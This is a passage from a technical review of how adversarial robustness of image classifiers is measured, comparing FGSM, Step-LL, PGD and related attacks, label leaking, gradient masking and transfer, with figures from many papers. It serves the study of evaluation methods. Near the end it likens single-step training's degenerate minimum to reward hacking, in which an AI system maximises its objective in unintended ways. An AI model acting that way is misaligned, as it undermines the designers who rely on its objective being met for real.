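In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on Inception v3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and values of ε from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. The smallest ε halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the true one. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), reports a top-1 error of about 63 to 69% for FGSM with ε from 2 to 32, so a sixteenfold increase in ε changed the error by about six percentage points at most.

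Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the fall towards zero at the largest values of ε occurs because FGSM's noise, which grows in proportion to ε, eventually destroys the content of the image, so that people can't recognise it either. This fall therefore has little to do with adversarial examples in the usual sense. They kept their later experiments to ε ≤ 16, where people see the change as slight noise if they notice it at all.

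Robust error certainly rose over the range of ε where FGSM's error was flat. Kurakin and colleagues report that an iterative version of Step-LL cut the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 network to 23.3% at ε = 2 and 0.7% at ε = 16. They also tested transfer between two copies of the network with different random initialisations. Raising ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the attacked copy by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled the other copy by more than 20%. The error rate on the attacked copy therefore barely reflected the harm added by the larger ε.

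### Why a single-step curve can flatten or fall

FGSM's error rate can fall as ε grows, although robust error cannot. Apart from clipping, FGSM moves each image along a fixed straight line and tests only the point reached by a full step of size ε. The classifier may be wrong along one stretch of that line and right again further on. The error curve flattens when increasing ε corrects about as many predictions as it makes wrong, and falls when it corrects more.

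Step-LL became less effective on ImageNet when ε increased from 8 to 16. Under this attack, the ordinary network of Kurakin and colleagues had 30.8% accuracy at ε = 2, 27.2% at both 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16. The increase of 2.3 percentage points means that Step-LL fooled the network on at least 1,150 of the 50,000 images at ε = 8 but not at ε = 16. The adversarial examples it found for those images at ε = 8 are also within the larger budget, so the network's true robust accuracy at ε = 16 is at most 27.2%.

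An evaluator can correct the error curve by counting an image as fooled at ε if the attack succeeded at any tested budget up to ε. The corrected curve never falls as ε increases, remains a valid lower bound on robust error, and is at least as high as the original. For FGSM, the correction needs no extra gradients, because the gradient at the unchanged image is the same for every ε.

Carlini and colleagues treat a fall in attack success at a larger budget as a likely sign of a flawed attack. Label leaking can also cause such a fall in networks trained on single-step examples. They recommend increasing ε until accuracy reaches zero, and they point out that some results are impossible. For example, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey. The classifier must then give them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes its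 robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. If measured accuracy at that budget is 30%, the attack is missing adversarial examples.

### Searching for the smallest ε

A researcher can search for the smallest ε that fools the model on each image instead of fixing ε in advance. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) built the software library *Foolbox* around this design. Its FGSM routine computes the gradient once, then searches for the shortest step along the gradient's sign that changes the label. They define a model's robustness as the size of the smallest change that fools it, averaged across images. Because any one search can fail, they recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds.

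The list of smallest changes gives the whole curve of error against ε, since the error at ε is the share of images whose smallest change is at most ε. The curve never falls as ε grows, but it can be too low because FGSM searches along only one line from each image. A binary search along that line saves time, but it can also miss a short stretch of wrong labels and return a larger ε than necessary.

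Many evaluations reduce the list to its mean or median, which Carlini and colleagues consider the most useful single number for attacks without a fixed budget. For model A the smallest changes are 0, 0, 2, 5, 7, 11, 13, 18, 25 and 40 steps, with a median of 9 and a mean of 12.1. A model whose smallest change was 9 steps on every image would have the same median but different robust errors. At ε = 8/255 its robust error would be zero, compared with 5 in 10 for model A. At ε = 16/255 it would be 10 in 10, compared with 7 in 10 for model A.

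The median can also hide a change in natural error. If model A began misclassifying images 3 and 4 without any attack, its natural error would double to 4 in 10, but the median would still be 9. An advantage of the median over the mean is that it can include failed searches. An evaluator can count each failure as a distance larger than any successful one, and the median stays finite as long as fewer than half the searches fail. The mean cannot be computed with failures unless the evaluator drops them, which removes the images on which the model may be most robust.

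### Comparing models with different clean accuracy

Two models often differ in natural error before any attack begins, and then the choice of measure can decide which one looks more robust. Besides robust error and boundary error, many papers report the attack success rate among images that the model initially classified correctly:

attack success = boundary error / (1 − natural error).

In an invented example, model C has a natural error of 5% and model D has a natural error of 20%. A perfect attack gives the following results.

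| ε | Boundary error, C and D | Attack success, C and D | Robust error, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 10% and **9%** | **10.5%** and 11.3% | **15%** and 29% |
| 4/255 | 30% and **20%** | 31.6% and **25.0%** | **35%** and 40% |
| 8/255 | 60% and **35%** | 63.2% and **43.8%** | 65% and **55%** |

Bold type marks the better model. At 2/255, model D is better only on boundary error. At 4/255 it is also better on attack success, and at 8/255 it is better on all three measures. The robust-error curves cross between 4/255 and 8/255. Because the attack is perfect, none of the disagreements between measures comes from missed adversarial examples.

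Robust error measures how often a classifier is wrong under attack, and attack success measures how easily an attacker can overturn a correct label. Boundary error is harder to interpret alone, because a model that labels few images correctly has few correct labels for an attack to overturn. A classifier that gives every image the same label has zero boundary error and zero attack success, so neither figure means much without the natural error.

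In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) report such a disagreement for models that predict income from tabular data. They added a fairness constraint to an adversarially trained logistic regression and attacked it with PGD at ε = 0.3. The constraint lowered attack success from 2.37% to 1.94%, which suggests greater robustness, but it also lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) under the same attack from 71.9% to 67.3%.

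The meaning of "robust accuracy" can depend on how the test images are chosen. *Busting the Paper Ballot* attacks 1,000 images that the target model has classified correctly, so its "robust accuracy" is one minus the attack success rate and doesn't count errors on unmodified images. Choosing images this way can also give each model a different test set. Testing two models only on images that both classify correctly would give them the same set, but would leave out images that only the more accurate model classifies correctly.

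### Settings other than ε

The budget ε limits how much an attack may change an image, so raising it can raise the robust error. The size α of the random step, the size and number of gradient steps, and the number of restarts affect only how well the attack searches within that budget. Changing them moves the measured error closer to or further from the robust error, which stays the same. A plot of error against the number of steps can therefore show whether an attack has converged, but not how larger changes to the images would affect the model's error.

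In a sweep over ε with R+FGSM, the same model can produce a gentle or a steep curve depending on how the researcher sets α. On a linear loss, the expected gain is proportional to ε − α. If α is always ε/2, doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 doubles the gain. If α is fixed at 4/255, the same change in ε triples the gain, and the expected gain at ε = 4/255 is zero. A paper should therefore state α for every budget.

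For iterative attacks, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, and prior work found ten random starts effective. But more steps do not always make an attack stronger. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps with fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, well below the best value they could reach. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and halves the step size when progress stalls.

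The steps must also be long enough to use the budget. An attack that starts at the unchanged input can move each value by at most the number of steps times the step size. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel value by 1 per step and increased the number of steps with ε, using 20 steps at ε = 16, so their attack could reach the edge of the budget. In the training attack of Rivas and Frank, ten steps of 0.01 could move an input by only 0.10, although the stated radius was 0.3. They acknowledge this, and their evaluation attack used a random start and steps of ε/5. If they had swept ε with the training attack, the curve would have been flat from 0.10 upwards only because of the step size.

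### Zero gradients in very confident models

Because FGSM uses only the signs of the slopes, rescaling the loss doesn't affect it, and high confidence might seem equally harmless. A classifier converts its class scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each by the total. With two classes, where z₁ is the logit of the true class and z₂ that of the other, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

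∇L = p₂ ∇(z₂ − z₁), where p₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(z₁ − z₂)).

The factor p₂ is the probability of the wrong class. It shrinks as the model becomes more confident, but it is always positive, so in exact arithmetic it cannot change a sign.

On a computer, however, a small enough p₂ rounds to exactly zero, which makes every slope zero too. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that taking the sign does not help in this case. FGSM then returns the original image, and R+FGSM returns the image with random noise of size α.

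*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports zero gradients in models that had no defence against attack. For one image of a filled-in mark, the network's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which makes p₂ about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. This is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the computed gradient was zero. A similar image, also from an undefended model, had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a p₂ of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a usable gradient. For a ResNet-20 network trained only on clear examples, the gradient was zero at the first step of PGD on all 500 filled ovals and all 500 empty ones.

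A second ResNet-20, trained with ambiguous marks as well, produced these accuracies under attack:

| Attack and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 72.1% | 75.1% | 66.8% | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Auto-PGD, difference of logits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255 the attacker may replace the whole image, so any accuracy above zero is a failure of the attack. Under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, accuracy is too high and rises with the budget. With a loss based on the difference of the two logits, which avoids the exponentials, the same attack fooled the network on every image at the smallest budget. The explanation fits less well for the network trained only on clear marks. There, FGSM with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to zero at 255/255, which it could not have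 done if its gradients had all been zero. One possible reason is that the FGSM and PGD runs differed in numerical precision.

Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss is another remedy. It changes no predicted label, since the highest logit stays the highest. Croce and Hein tried it on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD. Without the division almost every slope was zero and PGD was ineffective, while dividing the logits was enough to make the attack find many more errors. With three or more classes, the division also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, so some signs can change even in exact arithmetic. Croce and Hein therefore also propose a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits at all:

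−(z_y − the highest other logit) / (the highest logit − the third-highest logit),

where z_y is the logit of the true class. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) avoids the problem in a similar way, with an attack that uses gradients of logit differences.

Rounding can distort an attack even before the gradient reaches zero, because small gradient values lose accuracy and their signs may flip. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, reduce this error by dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest and multiplying by a factor derived from their analysis. A random start is less reliable because the gradient may also be zero at the new point.

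Any change in training that makes a classifier more confident can lower its measured error under FGSM or R+FGSM without moving its decision boundary. Evaluators can check for this with little computation by counting the test images whose gradient is exactly zero.

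## Experiments that run single-step and iterative attacks on the same models

If a researcher runs a single-step and an iterative attack on the same model and images at the same ε, the attack that causes fewer errors missed adversarial examples that the other found.

### The basic iterative method and PGD

The basic iterative method repeats FGSM with a smaller step. Starting from the unchanged image, x₀ = x, each round computes

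xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ))).

Here α is the size of each gradient step, and the clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and ran ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller.

PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues used, adds a random start:

1. Draw each pixel value at random from the range within ε of its original value.
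2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection, and under the ℓ∞ norm it is simple clipping.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 120, ε is 8, α is 2 and the random start is 125. If the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection returns to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 126. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot reverse direction in response to a later gradient.

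A pixel value that starts at one edge of its allowed range is 2ε away from the other edge. In a later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues therefore took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, for a total of 2.5ε, which is more than enough to cross the range. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) describe iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size, and draw it at random instead of fixing it.

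### Restarts, the choice of loss and the cost

A single run of PGD can end at a low local maximum of the loss, so evaluators often repeat it from new random starts. Under the usual scoring rule, given in *ME-Net* (2019), the classifier succeeds on an image only if none of the runs fools it. A run can also start from the unchanged image, as in the MNIST attack in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which by default runs once from that image and once from a random point.

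The number of gradients an attack computes is the number of steps per start times the number of starts. Twenty steps from one start take 20 times as many gradients as FGSM, and 100 steps from each of 20 starts take 2,000 times as many.

It is unclear how much the extra starts strengthen the attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. But a small difference in loss can still change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack grew to 100 steps. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, combined 100 steps with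 1,000 restarts and reduced accuracy to 52.9%. He used 1,000 test images, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the choice of images may account for some of the drop.

An attack's strength also depends on the loss it uses. Many attacks replace cross-entropy with the gap between the logit of the true class and the highest other logit, known as the Carlini-Wagner or margin loss. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on CIFAR-10. On a PGD-trained network, the margin loss was slightly weaker, leaving 48.1% accuracy compared with 47.2% for cross-entropy. On one of their own networks, it was slightly stronger, leaving 51.9% compared with 52.9%. Since the stronger loss can differ between networks, evaluators should run both if they have enough compute.

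Targeting a particular class can make a much larger difference. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues reduced the top-1 accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 to 25.9% at ε = 16, while the version that targets the least likely class reduced it to 0.7% with the same number of gradients.

Processing images in batches can weaken an attack because standard libraries average the loss over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. In *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, Redgrave and Crum (2023) attacked four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with batches of 1 to 128 images. Under an ℓ2 budget, the success rate of 32-step PGD on Inception v3 fell from 94.54% with single images to 85.47% with batches of 128. The effect was smaller under the ℓ∞ norm. Summing the loss instead of averaging it removed the effect,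 which they attribute to vanishing gradients, a problem also seen in very confident models.

### A random step or an extra gradient on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues compared three attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/256: Step-LL, R+Step-LL with α = ε/2, and an iterative attack that takes two gradient steps of ε/2 towards the least likely class. The table gives top-1 error, with top-5 error in brackets. An image counts as a top-5 error only if the true class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

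| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% (31.0%) | 70.5% (42.8%) | 78.5% (56.2%) |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% (42.7%) | 80.0% (57.1%) | 86.3% (70.2%) |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% (24.0%) | 56.3% (29.3%) | 69.9% (45.4%) |
| Inception v3 trained on Step-LL | 26.6% (9.0%) | 64.8% (37.1%) | 58.3% (29.6%) |
| Inception ResNet v2 trained on Step-LL | 21.4% (5.8%) | 37.5% (15.0%) | 41.6% (16.5%) |

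R+Step-LL and the two-step attack differ only in the first half of the perturbation budget, where R+Step-LL follows random signs and the two-step attack follows the gradient. Compared with random signs, following the gradient raised top-1 error by 6.3 to 13.6 percentage points on the three ordinary networks. On the Step-LL-trained Inception v3 it lowered the error by 6.5 points, so the gradient at the original image was a worse direction to follow than random signs. Gradient masking caused by the single-step training explains this result.

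The random step raised the error by 5.6 to 10.4 points on the ordinary networks and by more on the other two, although it should weaken the attack when the loss is linear. Part of the explanation may be that shortening the gradient step does not weaken Step-LL at this budget. When Kurakin and colleagues ran Step-LL on an ordinary Inception v3, the error was 2.3 points higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 16. If Tramèr and colleagues' copy behaved the same way, halving the gradient step would account for about two of the ten points that R+Step-LL gained there. The rest would have to come from the random step, either through the noise itself or through the better gradient at the new point.

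On MNIST, the random step helped less consistently. Tramèr and colleagues compared FGSM with R+FGSM on five ordinary networks, and adding the random step changed the error by between −1.6 and +5.0 points.

### When a random start weakens the attack

Wang and Zhang came to the opposite conclusion for single-step attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on single-step examples with random starts and attacked it at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy was 55.8% under FGSM and 63.6% under FGSM with a random start, so the random start weakened the attack. With seven steps of PGD, the random start raised accuracy only from 46.4% to 48.0%. They report that a random start has very little effect once the number of steps is large, and they left it out of their single-step evaluations.

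The two groups built the random start differently, but this difference cannot explain why Tramèr and colleagues found that it strengthened the attack while Wang and Zhang found that it weakened it. Wang and Zhang drew each value uniformly from the whole allowed range, took a gradient step of the full ε, and clipped the result. If the loss is linear, this attack increases it on average by 75% as much as FGSM does, whereas R+FGSM with α = ε/2 increases it by only 50% as much. If the form of the attack explained the results, Tramèr and colleagues should have seen the attack weaken more.

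Wang and Zhang also tried single-step attacks aimed at the least likely class. The random start weakened those too, raising accuracy on the same network from 75.5% to 79.8%, so the choice of target class does not explain the weakening.

The training method best explains the difference between single-step and iterative attack results, and Mądry and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks of two sizes at ε = 8/255, after both ordinary and PGD training. All figures are accuracies.

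| Network and training | Unchanged | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Small, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The random step strengthened FGSM by nearly eight points on both ordinary networks and weakened it by about four on both PGD-trained ones. All the networks faced the same attack on the same images with the same budget, so the random step can help even without ImageNet or its larger ε. Mądry and colleagues describe the random step only as small and give no α, which limits how closely these figures can be compared with the others.

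This pattern fits the theory if PGD training makes the loss close to linear within the budget. A random start then has little misleading curvature to avoid and mostly uses up budget. With a linear loss, the random-start attack should raise the loss 75% as much as FGSM does. On the three networks that Wang and Zhang trained with random starts, it lowered accuracy 72% to 78% as much as FGSM did, which is close to that prediction. The match could be partly luck, because accuracy need not fall in proportion to the loss.

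Of their three networks trained *without* random starts, two follow Tramèr and colleagues' pattern instead. The one trained on plain FGSM examples kept 99.1% accuracy under FGSM but only 68.6% when the attack began with a random start, and the one trained on Step-LL examples fell from 97.9% to 86.2%. Both had zero accuracy under seven steps of PGD. The third network was trained on examples aimed at the most likely wrong class, and it kept 37.6% accuracy under that attack. The random start slightly weakened the single-step attack on this network, raising accuracy from 70.7% to 73.0%.

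This matters when someone uses R+FGSM to compare models, because the random step can strengthen the attack on one model and weaken it on another. In the table above, the wide PGD-trained network leads its ordinary counterpart by 23.4 points under FGSM, 35.2 points under FGSM after a random step, and 42.3 points under 20 steps of PGD. The ranking is the same under all three attacks, but the lead under FGSM is little more than half the lead under PGD.

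### How much FGSM misses

In that table, accuracy under FGSM is 27 to 29 points higher than under 20-step PGD on the ordinary networks, and 8 to 10 points higher on the PGD-trained ones. The two groups differ less when the drop in accuracy from FGSM is expressed as a share of the drop from PGD, which is 68% to 71% on the ordinary networks and 75% to 78% on the PGD-trained ones. The gap in points is wider on the ordinary networks largely because they have far more boundary error to find.

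A small gap in points can also hide a large share of missed errors. For a PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

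FGSM lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, about a third of the 9.5-point drop from the strongest attack. Accuracy was still falling at 2,000 gradients per image, so a longer attack might have lowered it further.

On CIFAR-10, extra steps stop strengthening the attack sooner. Wang and Zhang trained their own copy of the wide PGD-trained network and measured 57.0% accuracy under FGSM. Under an iterative attack, accuracy was 51.2% with 7 steps, 47.6% with 20 and 47.2% with 100. *ME-Net* attacked a model of the same kind using 100 steps of size 4/255, and adding restarts lowered the model's accuracy from 43.8% to 41.9%.

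In recent papers, the gap between single-step and iterative attacks also depends on the perturbation budget and how the model was trained. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) ran FGSM and 20-step PGD on an ordinary MNIST classifier over a range of ε. At ε = 0.02, the two attacks gave nearly identical accuracies, with 97.58% under PGD. At 0.15, accuracy was 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD, and at 0.20 it was 27.89% and 6.02%. The gap was smaller at 0.20 than at 0.15 because PGD had few correct labels left to overturn.

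This floor also affects a result in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026). At ε = 0.1, an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 81.48% to 17.09% under FGSM and to 2.00% under ten steps of PGD. This ε is about 25/255, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, although the paper calls such perturbations minimal. Even a weak attack of that size makes a model misclassify most images.

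*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) appears to show a still wider gap, with a ResNet-50 at 52.46% accuracy under FGSM and 9.67% under PGD. However, the two attacks changed the images by very different amounts. The paper reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how closely the changed image matches the original, of 14.26 for FGSM and 38.25 for PGD. On the usual definition, these correspond to typical changes of about 49/255 and 3/255 per pixel value. FGSM therefore fooled fewer images with changes about sixteen times as large. This is strong evidence that FGSM overshot or moved in poor directions, but the results do not measure the gap between the attacks at the same ε.

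Adding steps to an already iterative attack now lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained models only slightly. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) tested methods that speed up adversarial training, and increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by less than one point for each of nine methods. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 4.9 to 7.9 points, so PGD had not found every adversarial example. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a similar further drop of 2.3 to 6.0 points after 100 steps of PGD, for eleven robust ImageNet classifiers at ε = 4/255.

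The gap between FGSM and PGD is small when ε is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, or when both attacks succeed on almost every image. It is large on ordinary networks at moderate ε, and largest on networks whose training has distorted the gradient near the images. PGD should never do worse than FGSM. In *Fortified Networks*, Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018) recommend checking that an iterative attack with small steps always outperforms a single large step, and they treat any exception as a possible sign of gradient masking.

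### When the gap changes the ranking

FGSM can misrank even two models that both resist PGD to a useful degree, as Wang and Zhang's results show.

They trained one CIFAR-10 network on single-step adversarial examples with a random start, each aimed at the most likely wrong class. This network was more accurate than their PGD-trained network under FGSM (62.6% against 57.0%) but less accurate under 20 steps of PGD (43.4% against 47.6%). Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have made the wrong network look more robust, by more than five points.

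The order also reversed on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They compared a PGD-trained network with one trained on altered images and altered labels. The network trained with altered labels led by 66.9% to 61.0% under FGSM but trailed by 40.9% to 43.4% under a 100-step attack using the margin loss. Its lowest score under any of the attacks was also below the PGD-trained network's lowest. With longer training and a smaller perturbation limit during training, the same method beat PGD training under every attack they report for SVHN, so the reversal applies to particular networks and not to the method as a whole.

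### The reversal under transfer

An attack that is stronger on the model used to compute it can be weaker on other models. Kurakin and colleagues computed adversarial examples for 1,000 ImageNet images on one Inception v3 at ε = 16. They then classified these examples with a second Inception v3, trained from a different random initialisation, and with an Inception v4. Their main measure, the transfer rate, is the share of examples fooling the first network that also fool the network being tested. They also report the error rate over all 1,000 images.

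| Attack | Error on the source network | Transfer rate to the copy and to v4 | Error over all images on the copy and on v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% and 47% | 52% and 45% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% and 33% | 51% and 42% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 13% and 9% | 32% and 27% |

The least-likely-class attack fooled the source network on every image but barely raised the error rates of the other networks, which already misclassify about 22% of unchanged images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they run on.

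FGSM leads the basic iterative method by ten points or more in transfer rate, but by only one to three points over all images. One reason for the difference is that FGSM fools fewer images on the source model, and those are likely to be the easier ones to fool. In top-5 error, FGSM's lead is clear even over all images, at 28% against 17% on the copy.

The random step also reduces transfer. Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL and R+Step-LL examples on each of their five ImageNet networks and tested them on the other four. The random step lowered the top-1 error in all 20 pairings, although it had raised the error on all five networks in direct attacks. The drop was 1.2 to 3.6 points between ordinary networks and reached 9.7 points when the source was a Step-LL-trained network. A plausible reason is that other networks share part of the gradient's direction, while the random signs, which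 use half the budget, should have little effect on them.

Mądry and colleagues did not find that iteration made attacks transfer less well on CIFAR-10. When they moved examples between two independently initialised copies of their small, ordinarily trained network, accuracy was 32.9% under FGSM and 6.6% under seven steps of PGD. The transferred PGD examples lowered accuracy more than FGSM examples computed on a network's own gradients, which left it at 27.5%. When the target was PGD-trained and the source was not, both attacks transferred about equally badly, with the wide network's accuracy at 85.6% under FGSM and 86.0% under PGD.

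These results are hard to reconcile fully. Similarity between source and target cannot fully explain the difference, because Kurakin and colleagues also used two copies of one architecture. They took up to 20 small steps on ImageNet, whereas Mądry and colleagues took seven larger ones on CIFAR-10, and an attack with fewer steps has less opportunity to overfit to the source model.

Later work supports treating the reversal as a tendency. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) presents the trade-off between strength and transfer as established. But *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers through substitute models at ε = 8/255 and found that FGSM transferred less well than the basic iterative method and PGD. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) tracked the loss on other models as the number of iterations grew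 and observed overfitting in two common iterative attacks. It then shrank the steps as the attack proceeded, which improved transfer.

Much current research tries to keep the strength of iterative attacks without this loss. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of transfer attacks, covers methods such as averaging the current gradient with one computed a step ahead, and searching for broad, flat peaks of the loss function instead of sharp ones. An evaluator who uses FGSM for a transfer test because of the early ImageNet results may therefore be choosing the weaker attack.

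## Experiments on models trained against single-step attacks

Single-step attacks are least reliable on models trained on examples of the same attack. This training lowers the loss on the images the attack produces, but can do so without making the model robust. Researchers have documented three forms of this failure: label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting.

### Label leaking

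Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, replacing half of the images in each batch with FGSM examples, and tested it with FGSM. They also ran the experiment using Step-LL for both training and testing. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack in training and testing | Unchanged | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
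|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unchanged images, so the FGSM score at ε = 8 overestimates robust accuracy by at least 12.1 points. At that budget, the attack changed the model's prediction from wrong to right on at least 6,050 images.

Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to FGSM's use of the true label. The attack computes the gradient of the loss on that label, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on the label. They believe the pattern is simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise. They define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. The effect vanished under attacks that ignore the true label and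 under iterative attacks, presumably because iterative attacks produce more varied patterns.

A single-step attack that uses the true label can reveal that label to the classifier, as a one-pixel example shows. Suppose that all images are identical, that half belong to class A and half to class B, and that the classifier returns A when the score δ − 4δ³ is positive and B otherwise, where δ is the change to the pixel. Unchanged images all score zero, so accuracy on them is 50%. The slope of the score at δ = 0 is 1. For an image of class A, FGSM with ε = 1 therefore lowers the pixel to δ = −1 to reduce the score, but the score there is 3 and the classifier returns A. For an image of class B, FGSM raises the pixel to δ = 1, where the score is −3 and the classifier returns B. Accuracy under FGSM is 100%, even though moving each pixel the other way would always cause an error. If FGSM used the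 predicted label instead of the true one, accuracy would return to 50%.

Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against testing robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label. They recommend using the network's predicted label instead, or a method such as Step-LL. Their advice on predicted labels applies to testing, because training on examples made with those labels barely helped. After 90,000 steps of such training, a network had 43.2% accuracy under ordinary FGSM at ε = 2, compared with 40.7% for a network without adversarial training.

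Accuracy above the clean level is a sure sign that something is wrong, but labels can also leak when accuracy stays below that level. Kurakin and colleagues found 79 leaked labels in 10,000 at ε = 0.3 on the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples. FGSM caused far more errors than leaks, so the overall result still looked like that of a working attack. Kurakin and colleagues also saw FGSM accuracy rise with ε on a network trained only on Step-LL examples, from 72.9% at ε = 2 to 76.2% at ε = 8, and attributed such rises to label leaking. Label leaking cannot fully explain them, because the table also shows a smaller rise under Step-LL, which never uses the true label.

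A single-step score is still untrustworthy when the attack avoids using the true label. A network trained on Step-LL examples kept 73.9% accuracy under Step-LL at ε = 16, but only 1.5% under the iterative version of the same attack, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Under the basic iterative method, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network at every budget tested.

### The two minima of single-step training

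Tramèr and colleagues examined this Step-LL-trained network to find out why its robustness disappeared. Where adversarial training aims to minimise the worst-case loss, single-step training minimises only the loss at the one image that the attack produces:

min over θ of E [ L(θ, x_adv, y) ].

A flexible enough network can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change to an image causes a high loss. It can also develop a loss so curved near each image that the gradient leads the attack to a harmless point, while other points within the budget still have high loss. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution a degenerate minimum. Both solutions have about the same low training loss, so training does not favour the robust one.

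The degenerate minimum exists because the attack computes x_adv from the network's own parameters. Each training step changes both how the network responds to adversarial examples and which examples the attack finds next. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI system maximises its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

### Evidence that the gradients mislead

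Tramèr and colleagues measured the approximation ratio, which is the average fraction of the maximum possible loss that Step-LL reaches. Because the true maximum is unknown, they used the loss from an iterative attack in its place. If training had led to the degenerate minimum, this ratio should be lower on the adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one.

| Measurement | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on Step-LL |
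|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of the single-step and iterative changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
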